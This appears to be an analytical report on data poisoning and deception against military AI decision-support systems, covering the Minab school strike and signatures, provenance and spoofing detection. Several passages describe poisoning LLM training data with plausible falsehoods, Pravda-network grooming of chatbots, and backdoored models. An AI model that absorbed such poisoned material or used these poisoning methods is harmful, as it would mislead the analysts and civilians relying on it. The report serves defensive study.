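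Those filters check whether a document is well formed, not whether it is true, so they offer little protection against well-written falsehoods. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined a service through which opponents of AI feed deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. Two-thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. Output from the service has already entered Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models.

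Plausible falsehoods may be harder to remove from training data than crude ones. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

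## What has happened in practice?

Most of what researchers know about data poisoning comes from attacks on their own models. Discussions of military AI often treat these experiments as equal in weight to real events, which are a different kind of evidence. The evidence falls into four grades.

| Grade of evidence | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation seen in war | Decoys, camouflage, recorded voices, false navigation signals | Whether any of it misled an AI-DSS |
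| Manipulation seen against civilian AI | Propaganda that turns up in chatbots' answers | Whether military systems read the same material |
| Laboratory results | Poisoned datasets, backdoors, misleading patterns | Whether they work outside controlled conditions |
| Forecasts | Expert workshops, scenarios, policy essays | Whether the events will happen |

The American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab is the best-known failure of military data in recent years, but it fits none of these grades because no enemy is known to have manipulated anything.

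### Decoys, camouflage and recorded voices in Ukraine

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices where there were no soldiers. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere, clearing mines and firing machine guns while drones flew overhead. They took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

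This account involves no software on the Russian side, but a microphone connected to an AI-DSS would have picked up the same voices. In Ryan and Singer's summary, US doctrine treats the enemy commander's thinking as the target of deception and the enemy's sensors as a way to reach it. NATO doctrine adds that a deception should reinforce what the commander already believes, and that the enemy's own sensors should be able to confirm it. Agreement between two sensors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

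Ryan and Singer also distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that reduces it by making a wrong answer attractive. If software reports its confidence, a fall in that confidence might alert the staff to the first kind, but the second kind would raise it.

In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had deceived Russian forces with wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. Russian drones detected the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The count came from a Ukrainian official, who had an interest in reporting a high number.

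Russia's practice of covering parked bombers with car tyres comes closer to an attack on a model. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Moore was not describing an actual strike that had missed.

Ordinary camouflage also works against software. A Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe today's models, but they suggest that an enemy may not need a specially designed pattern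 if smoke or netting can create conditions in which a model already performs badly.

These examples do not provide a success rate. Ryan and Singer based their study on field visits, interviews with political and military leaders in Ukraine and Israel, doctrine, and social media posts, and a US European Command programme partly funded it. They found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the war's lessons had examined deception. At Lyptsi, the defenders were also facing an all-robot assault for the first time, so it is impossible to say how much the loudspeakers contributed.

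### False positions at sea and in the air

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and anyone with a receiver can collect the messages. Somebody can create a false track either by spoofing a ship's satellite navigation receiver, so that the crew unknowingly broadcasts a wrong position, or by inserting invented messages without involving the ship.

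In June 2021, AIS ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News that public webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa at the time. It is not publicly known who produced the false tracks. They were plausible, since HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea five days later, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots.

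Mass interference is far more common. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Much of this interference is probably aimed at drones and missiles, and civilian traffic happens to be within range.

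The scale of this kind of spoofing makes it easy to document, because thousands of uninvolved receivers record it, and makes many of the errors easy to reject. For example, software can discard a position that puts a tanker at an airport. The false positions of the two warships off Sevastopol were plausible, and it took a source outside AIS to expose them. A plausible false track may therefore be more dangerous to an AI-DSS than many obviously false ones.

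### The Pravda network and civilian chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of roughly 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the organisation reasonably inferred that the articles might be intended for the programs that collect training data and the search tools that chatbots use.

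Two audits in 2025 differed widely on how often chatbots repeat such material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found it in about a third of answers. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an article by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
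| Questions | 15 false claims spread by the network, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious form | Questions on Russian disinformation, including claims with little reliable coverage |
| Answers repeating a false claim | About 33% | 5% |
| Explanation offered | The network has contaminated chatbots | Chatbots fall back on the network where better sources are missing |

The choice of prompts explains much of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the false claim was true or came from an imagined user who wanted help spreading it. These prompts are a fair test of what a propagandist can get from a chatbot, but they give a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will receive.

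In a third audit, published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put differently worded questions to the same chatbots. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones, or 18% overall. If wording had the same effect in NewsGuard's test, neutral questions would have produced false claims in roughly 18–19% of answers (33% × 10/18). The comparison is rough because citing a source is not the same as repeating a falsehood, but it suggests that wording alone does not explain the difference between 33% and 5%.

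The rest of the gap probably comes from which claims the auditors chose and how they counted hedged answers. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network in 8% of answers, mainly on subjects about which reliable outlets had published little, which they call "data voids". There may be no accurate pages to counter a false claim about a village council, for example, while there are hundreds about a famous event.

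The low rate is therefore less reassuring for intelligence staff than for the public. An analyst may ask whether a particular brigade has crossed a particular river, a subject that few reliable pages cover. Neither audit tested such questions, and newer models have replaced the chatbots they examined. The audits also recorded only the chatbots' answers, so they can't establish whether the false claims came from training data or from pages retrieved at the time.

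### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The intelligence behind the strike was apparently genuine but years out of date.

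The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

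The site remained on the target list. US Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded, and said that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). By the day of the strike, the official record had been wrong for at least nine years, and a correction had existed somewhere in the US government for more than six.

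Reports differ on how the US military missed its last chances to catch outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Officials cited by 凤凰网 said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The two accounts are compatible if different people made the two mistakes, or if the warnings never reached the screens staff were watching. Outsiders can't tell without the investigation's findings.

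The role of AI is also in dispute. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about that many. This does not mean that software selected the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026) quotes former military leaders as saying that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. The former leaders were describing the usual procedure, not what they knew of this case.

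Later reports, based on leaks from the investigation, give software a larger role but still not the main one. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the findings it describes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The error began with a record that people had made and failed to update. Software seems to have sped up the process, and may have given a false sense that the record had been checked. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

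Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A spokesperson also said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Both statements may be correct, but a serious problem remains. Nobody will check how old a record is if the supplier does not and the staff believe that the product does.

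The Pentagon has released very little. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command received the findings of a separate investigation in April. One source accused the command of blocking anyone from looking into them. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

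Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Kaine asked seven questions on 24 July, including how analysts can report doubts about a target and who still had to approve the report. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

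The case shows the difference between integrity and truth more clearly than the plywood howitzer does. According to available accounts, the record of the naval base came from an authorised source and nobody had tampered with it, so a check for unauthorised changes would have found nothing. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic problem as a record that was not updated when the site changed. The record is also an example of what Pfaff calls foundational data, the slow-changing layer that staff use to interpret everything else. Some mundane defences would have helped: a date of last verification that stays attached to the entry wherever it goes, a link between the analyst's note and the target database, and a rule that somebody must resolve an age warning before approving a strike.

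### Three views of the military risk

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They point to the spread of AI-DSS in the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and to reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Their argument does not depend on a past case, because the more a force relies on a body of data, the more an enemy gains by corrupting it. They also warn of consequences for civilians who use data. This could happen in ship tracking, where port authorities and shipping companies read the same AIS messages as navies.

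However, an enemy with an incentive to manipulate a system still has to know what the system reads, gain access to those sources and produce a falsehood that serves the enemy's purpose. Planting falsehoods on the open web solves only the problem of access.

Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI changes the consequences of existing cyber vulnerabilities but creates no fundamentally new kind. Once NATO depends on AI-DSS, interference with data, models or computing hardware could affect its ability to see, decide and act under pressure. Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable element, because they are exposed to phishing and cognitive bias and may lose skills as machines take over their tasks.

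The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, produced the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It began with a review of public documents and interviews with experts. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the resulting assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, and the project developed future scenarios. This method is useful for collecting informed judgement and finding assumptions that experts do not share. The study did not count incidents or test systems, so its conclusions about how attacks would unfold are forecasts.

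Whether the attack is "new in kind" depends on how broadly one describes it. Backdooring a model is a form of tampering with a supplier's product, which is an old technique. But an intruder has to change ordinary software's code to alter it, while an attacker can sometimes poison a model just by publishing text. The difference matters because a force that took Kunertova's view too literally might conclude that its existing cyber defences were enough. Kunertova does not conclude this, and recommends rehearsed secondary systems for passing on information.

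DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, takes the most cautious view of the evidence. In *SABER*, a page on its programme for testing battlefield AI, it says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoning and of physical patterns that mislead models. But it adds that they usually test these attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The risks to deployed systems therefore "remain largely unknown". The agency also says the means to assess such systems are still limited, so the absence of demonstrations is partly due to a lack of testing.

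These views conflict less than they appear to, since they address separate questions about an enemy's motives, the nature of the weakness and the strength of the evidence. The war in Ukraine already supports Bresnick and Probasco on deception aimed at sensors. On poisoned training data, DARPA's description fits the public record better. Much of the writing on data poisoning still describes what could happen. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, for example, argues that such techniques "may also compromise" American surveillance, targeting and logistics systems.

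### Why the public record is incomplete

A manipulation enters the public record only if the victim notices that something is wrong, recognises it as an attack and lets the information out (or if the attacker talks about it). Ignoring the attacker, the expected number of public cases is

public cases = attempts × P(noticed) × P(recognised as an attack) × P(published),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

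To illustrate with invented numbers, if victims notice 10% of attempts to poison data, recognise half of those as attacks and publish a fifth of the ones they recognise, 1% of attempts become public (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20). If attempts are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 attempts becomes public (0.99^100). For wooden launchers used as decoys, the same probabilities might be 90%, 95% and 50%, because a destroyed decoy leaves wooden debris. About 43% of those attempts would then become public. Even if both methods were equally common, the public record would contain about 43 times as many decoy cases.

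Recognizing an attack may be the weakest step in protecting an AI-DSS. Kunertova warns that complex AI-enabled systems can fail through ordinary accidents, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from a malfunction. If staff mistake an attack for the effects of bad weather or data drift, they will repair the system without recording an attack. They could also wrongly blame an enemy for a malfunction, because that may be less embarrassing than admitting their database was out of date.

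Publication also depends on who benefits. Ukraine had reasons to describe decoys that had already worked, while an attacker with a backdoor in an enemy's model would lose that access by disclosing it. Victims are reluctant to reveal which systems they use and their weaknesses. Such secrecy can extend even to failures that no enemy caused, as it did after Minab. According to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

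## What can digital signatures and records of origin prove?

Staff who suspect manipulation often can't tell whether anyone has altered their data. A digital signature lets them check almost instantly which key holder approved the data and whether the data have changed since. It can't show whether the data were true when signed.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common method, "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of a drone picture changes its code just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same code. But a hash only reveals tampering if an intruder can't replace it along with the picture.

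A digital signature solves this by combining the hash with a secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, an older signature method, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the picture's hash is 4, the drone calculates 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. Headquarters calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the picture it received. If somebody had altered the picture so that its hash was 5, it would not match the 4 calculated from the signature.

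Anyone can break the toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which reveals the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers can't factor in practice, but a large enough quantum computer could. Quantum-resistant signatures rely on other mathematical problems.

Headquarters also has to know that the public key belongs to the drone. A certificate is a statement linking the key to the drone, signed by an authority that headquarters already trusts. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), checking a signed media file consists of comparing the hash with the file and following the certificates back to a trusted authority.

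People can add entries to an append-only log but can't change existing ones unnoticed, because each entry contains the hash of the one before. Suppose entry 1 records the picture's arrival at 14:02, entry 2 a crop at 14:10 and entry 3 the classifier's label at 14:11. If somebody later alters the time in entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 3. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes in every later entry, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes authenticating photographs with a log shared among a consortium. Because the log contains hashes instead of pictures, it doesn't reveal what a picture shows, but anyone who has the original can check it against the log.

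### The howitzer picture, step by step

The table applies these tools to the drone picture of the howitzer.

| Step | What the software checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and signing | That the camera is running certified software | The camera does not sign |
| Compression on board | That the original's signature is valid | The drone sends no signed copy |
| Transmission | That the file matches its hash and the certificate leads to a trusted authority | The ground station requests the file again, then quarantines it |
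| Cropping | That the original is valid and the analyst has permission to edit | The crop stays out of the knowledge base |
| Storage | That the stored files still match the log | Staff restore a clean copy and look for the cause |
| Classification | That the picture and the model file are both valid | The analyst gets a warning instead of a label |
| Training the next model | That the database passes its certificate check | Developers abort the run and audit the database |

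When a camera captures an image, it can sign other information along with the pixels. The design in *Signing Right Away* (2025) adds the device's identity and proof that certified software in a protected part of the chip made the signature. Signing as close to the sensor as possible leaves fewer opportunities to alter the data before it is signed. In September 2026, Apple announced a phone with an optional mode in which the camera sensor signs its own data, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

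Compressing a picture changes the file, so the sensor's signature no longer matches. Apple avoids this problem by uploading the complete raw picture. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) explains that a program on Apple's servers then verifies the signatures, converts the picture into an ordinary image file and adds a new signature. A drone with a weak radio link can't send the raw picture, so it needs protected hardware on board to compress and re-sign it. The drone can also keep the signed original, which analysts can compare with the compressed version if the drone lands.

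The analyst who crops the picture signs the crop together with the original's hash. The classifier's label can likewise include the hashes of the picture and of the model that produced the label. If developers discover months later that this version of the model contained a backdoor, they can use its hash to find every label it produced.

A failed hash check doesn't show why the data changed, since both radio noise and forgery can cause a failure. The NSA and its partner agencies advise people who download training data to discard anything that fails, which is sensible when millions of other images remain. With live intelligence, the same rule would let an enemy destroy evidence by corrupting a few bits, so quarantining data that fails is better than discarding it.

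### The integrity practices in the joint guidance

Four of the ten practices in the agencies' May 2025 guidance bear directly on integrity:

- **Provenance.** Organisations should use authoritative sources where possible, log the path that data take through the AI system, and keep the record in a signed, append-only ledger.
- **Hashes.** They should use hashes to check that data have not changed in storage or in transit.
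- **Signatures.** They should adopt quantum-resistant signatures, sign the original data and have whoever makes a revision sign it.
- **Trusted infrastructure.** They should process data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that isolate sensitive operations, and use a "zero trust" design, in which being on the network doesn't earn a user or device any trust.

Access controls help too, by limiting who can change anything. Encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly protect confidentiality.

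When it released the guidance, NSA (2025) called it critically relevant to the Pentagon and its contractors. But the advice on quantum-resistant signatures refers to datasets for training and fine-tuning, so an armed force has to work out how to sign live sensor data. The agencies also concede that an append-only database conflicts with the need to delete material that is no longer relevant. A compromise would be to delete the file but keep its hash and the log entry.

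A digital signature can reveal changes made to data after signing, but not before. If a curator signs a dataset that has already been poisoned, the signature will still be valid. The agencies note that data scraped directly from the web has no original, curated version that anyone could hash.

### Content credentials

Content credentials apply the same tools to photographs, video and sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the standard. Software or a camera attaches a signed block of data, called a manifest, that records the file's origin and edits. A "hard binding" ties the manifest to the file through a hash. A "soft binding" uses an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, so a checker can find the manifest again if someone removes it. NATO's labelling standards bind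 labels to data similarly.

Units can use the system offline if they copy the certificates beforehand, as NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) points out. In a journalistic trial similar to the drone example, a photographer documented a conflict with a prototype Canon camera that signed each picture, and software tracked every later edit. Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* reports that the team published only two of the photographs with their records, because of the risks of documenting a conflict. A detailed history of a military picture could likewise help an enemy find the people or equipment behind it.

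The standard's main limit, as the plywood gun illustrates, is that valid credentials do not make the content true. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The report comes from Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, so even a backer of the standard acknowledges this limit.

Other limits are practical. A screenshot or an upload to social media can separate a picture from its manifest. The Canadian broadcaster CBC (2025) reports that the networks that deliver web content often strip credentials, especially when they resize images. Much open-source material will therefore arrive without credentials. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) lists limited support for live streaming among the standard's problems, which matters for drone video.

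*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reported more serious faults in version 2.2 of the standard. The software that creates credentials and the software that checks them did not agree on the trusted timestamp, so an attacker could change it. Checking tools accepted signatures from certificates known to be compromised. The hash did not cover some parts of a file, so changes there went undetected. The researchers, one of whom works at the NSA, concluded that the standard was not yet ready for reliable use. Version 2.3 adopted some of their fixes. An armed force that runs its own certificates and checking tools could tighten several of these rules, but it should not assume that a commercial product has done so.

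### Valid signatures on false data

A drone signs a spoofed position or a picture of a plywood howitzer just as it signs genuine data, so independent evidence is needed to expose the falsehood.

A genuine device can also sign an image it did not capture. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture by exploiting a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the tools to check, the picture correctly failed.

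Insiders are harder to stop because a disloyal or deceived analyst signs with a valid key. The signature makes the analyst traceable, and the log lists everything else signed with that key. A force can also require two people to sign any change to a target record, though this takes more time and staff.

An insider threat can also come from an approved program. Husain and Nguyen ran two server programs in their own test system and listed both as approved in its log. Both passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could rebuild a small version of the picture almost perfectly. The experiment was about privacy, but the same limit applies to integrity: a log of approved software can prove which program ran, but not that it did only what it should. Similarly, a supplier's signature proves where a model came from,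 but a model with a backdoor would carry the same valid signature.

### Stolen keys and old pictures

A drone carries its private key over enemy territory. Secure hardware makes the key hard to extract. On Google's Pixel 10 phones, for instance, a security chip creates and stores the keys, and Google certifies them only after checking that they came from such a chip (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). But an enemy who captures a working drone may not need to extract the key if the drone will still sign whatever its camera records.

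The authority can revoke a stolen key by announcing that it is no longer valid, but the announcement has to reach everyone who checks signatures. A brigade that has no connection for six hours may accept forgeries for that long. Certificates that expire after a day would limit the damage without any announcement, but a friendly drone that couldn't renew its certificate in time would also fail the check.

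Revocation may also have to apply retroactively. 9to5Mac reported that Apple may withdraw earlier authentications if it finds that a sensor could have been compromised. Similarly, a headquarters would have to review every assessment that relied on the drone since the earliest date the enemy could have had the key. The log makes this review possible, but staff would have to carry it out.

In a replay attack, an enemy records a signed picture and sends it again, perhaps a month later. The signature is still valid, so the enemy doesn't need to steal a key. The defence is to sign the time together with the picture and to reject anything too old or already received. Apple's system uses two time tokens, one for the earliest possible time of capture and one for the latest. If a drone obtained its first token at 14:00 and could not get the second until 16:30, the tokens would show only that the picture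 was taken between those times. That would be enough to reject a picture from last year, but not to establish whether a gun in the picture was still there at 16:00.

A protected clock on the device can narrow the gap. The Pixel 10 has one that produces signed timestamps without a connection, but it keeps time offline only as long as the phone stays on. A military version would also need a time source that the enemy can't spoof, which rules out relying on satellite navigation alone.

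### Older equipment and AI summaries

Many sensors and radios now in service can't sign their data. A ground station can sign it on arrival, but this protects the data only from then on. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that devices need secure enclaves. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate show how secure the signing device was. A headquarters could use a similar scale to show analysts whether the sensor, the ground station or nobody signed a picture.

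Treating unsigned data as false would be a mistake. In its guidance on content credentials, the NSA warns that media should not automatically be trusted less because it lacks provenance information, since the creator may have left it out for technical or privacy reasons. That policy would also let an enemy discredit a genuine picture by stripping its signature. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for those that make authentic material look fake or fake material look authentic.

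An AI summary may not carry over its sources' signatures, even when all of them are valid. Content credentials are less tested for text than for any other medium, and text often can't hold file-level metadata. A practical answer is to attach source links to each sentence. The evening briefing's claim about an artillery battery would then link to the classifier's label, the radio intercept and the villager's post, and a reader would see that the post had no signature. The retrieval software should add these links, because a language model that writes its own references may get them wrong. A SHA-256 hash adds only 32 bytes per link, but readers need a connection to the knowledge base to open the source.

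### The cost on slow and broken links

Quantum-resistant signatures take longer to compute than conventional ones, but the difference is too small to matter in most cases. In *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), signing took about 21 microseconds with ECDSA, a widely used conventional method, and 185 with a version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant one. A drone's processor would probably be slower than the test computer, but the signature's size is a bigger drawback than the computing time. The table shows how long each kind of signature would take to send over a radio link of 9,600 bits per second, a speed chosen for illustration.

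| Method | Quantum-resistant | Signature size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | No | 71 bytes | 0.06 seconds |
| Falcon-512 | Yes | about 655 bytes | 0.5 seconds |
| ML-DSA | Yes | 2.4–4.6 kB | 2–4 seconds |
| SLH-DSA | Yes | 7.9–35.7 kB | 7–30 seconds |

The ECDSA size comes from *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) and the Falcon size from *Performance Analysis and Deployment Considerations of Post-Quantum Cryptography for Consumer Electronics* (2025). The other two sizes come from *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), which recommends SLH-DSA for signatures that are made rarely and have to last, such as those on a device's built-in software.

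The smallest ML-DSA signature adds about 1% to the 167 seconds it takes to send a 200 kB picture over this link. It slows short messages far more. A 100-byte position report takes less than a tenth of a second without a signature and about 2 seconds with one, or 25 times as long. One signature for 100 reports would cut the extra data to 24 bytes per report, but the receiver would have to wait for the whole batch, and in the simplest design one lost report would make the check fail for all 100. Batches might suit routine fuel returns, but not urgent messages such as calls for artillery fire.

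There is little military evidence on these burdens. At NetModX, a US Army network experiment in 2021, engineers tested provenance tracking over tactical radios with limited connectivity, according to Janes. FCW's *Data trust and connectivity challenge Army network innovators* (2021) reported that they wanted to protect messages and positions, including those in calls for fire or for a medic, from insiders and from changes in transit. They chose what GCN (2021) called a "blockchain-light" log, which needs less computing power than an ordinary blockchain. No public military trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how such a system performed. The most useful figure would be the share of genuine messages that fail their checks when an enemy jams the link, because staff who see too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

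## How can false data be found when its signature is valid?

To find false data with a valid signature, software or staff have to compare its content with the laws of motion, the usual pattern of such data, or a source that the enemy did not reach. Each comparison misses some manipulations and raises some false alarms, and in practice the false alarms often determine whether the comparison is usable.

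### Physics and history

Ship tracking provides some of the best public evidence on such checks, because the data are plentiful and ships move predictably. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. The software used in the study flagged a ship's reported position if it lay on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from the ship's predicted position. The prediction came from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, which estimates the next position from the ship's recent course and speed and corrects itself with each new report.

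A single odd position is weak evidence of spoofing, so the software counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's positions within 30 minutes failed a test. It then looked for areas where several ships had such episodes at once, because a faulty transponder affects only one ship, while a spoofing transmitter affects every receiver in range. This left 31 hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the part of the Red Sea where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground months later.

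The study can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how much spoofing took place. Its rough test of false alarms used 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships, and never more than 1%.

Because of the same strict rules, the method misses displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour, and interference with a single ship. It would probably have accepted the false tracks of the two warships off Sevastopol, because they were plausible and no wider group of ships shared them. An enemy who wants to hide one convoy has no reason to falsify the positions of ships across the whole region. Checks of this kind are therefore better at detecting mass interference than a deception tailored to one commander.

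Most implausible data also have innocent causes. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, Park, Cho and Son (2026) applied a similar method to 966 million messages from Korean waters. They first removed about 3.4 million messages that came from ships sharing an identity number or from equipment that had re-sent an old position with a new time. Such re-sent positions make a moving ship appear to jump backwards. About a million implausible movements remained. Of these, 870,000 came from 76 ships with persistent faults, and only 424, or about one in 2,400, were part of the 48 events that looked like spoofing.

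Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) found in *SeaSpoofFinder* that, even with those filters, harmless data gaps and apparent jumps back to port could pass as spoofing where traffic is dense. They also caution that ship-tracking data alone can't establish who is responsible.

### A second instrument

A drone can also check its satellite position against a different kind of measurement. Its motion sensors register acceleration and rotation, which a false satellite signal doesn't affect. But their small errors add up, so they are accurate only for short periods. Positions from phone networks are less precise, but their errors don't build up.

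Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, combined network positions with motion-sensor data. In simulated attacks on a self-driving car, their method caught about 88% of false positions at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 99% at 10%. They also tested ordinary phones at a site in Norway where the organisers transmitted real spoofing signals. A version that used only phone networks caught 36% of false positions at a 5% false-alarm rate and 54% at 15%. Network positions there were sparse and noisy, and adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 32%.

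These rates apply to single positions. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a phone that reports its position every second would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. A usable system would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row, an approach Liu and Papadimitratos did not study. According to the survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), developers may also have to set a different alarm threshold for each device, because motion sensors vary in quality.

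The method also assumes that the attacker may jam the phone network but does not falsify its positions or the data from other sources. This assumption is reasonable for a driver in peacetime, but near a front line the enemy may have destroyed the network or taken it over. A drone can instead compare the ground below with stored images, if the landmarks are still standing.

### Honest majorities

When several sources report the same quantity, the sensor fusion method determines how much a false report can shift the combined estimate. Suppose five sensors estimate the distance to the howitzer, which is really about 10 km away.

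| Reports (km) | False reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 25.0 | 1 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
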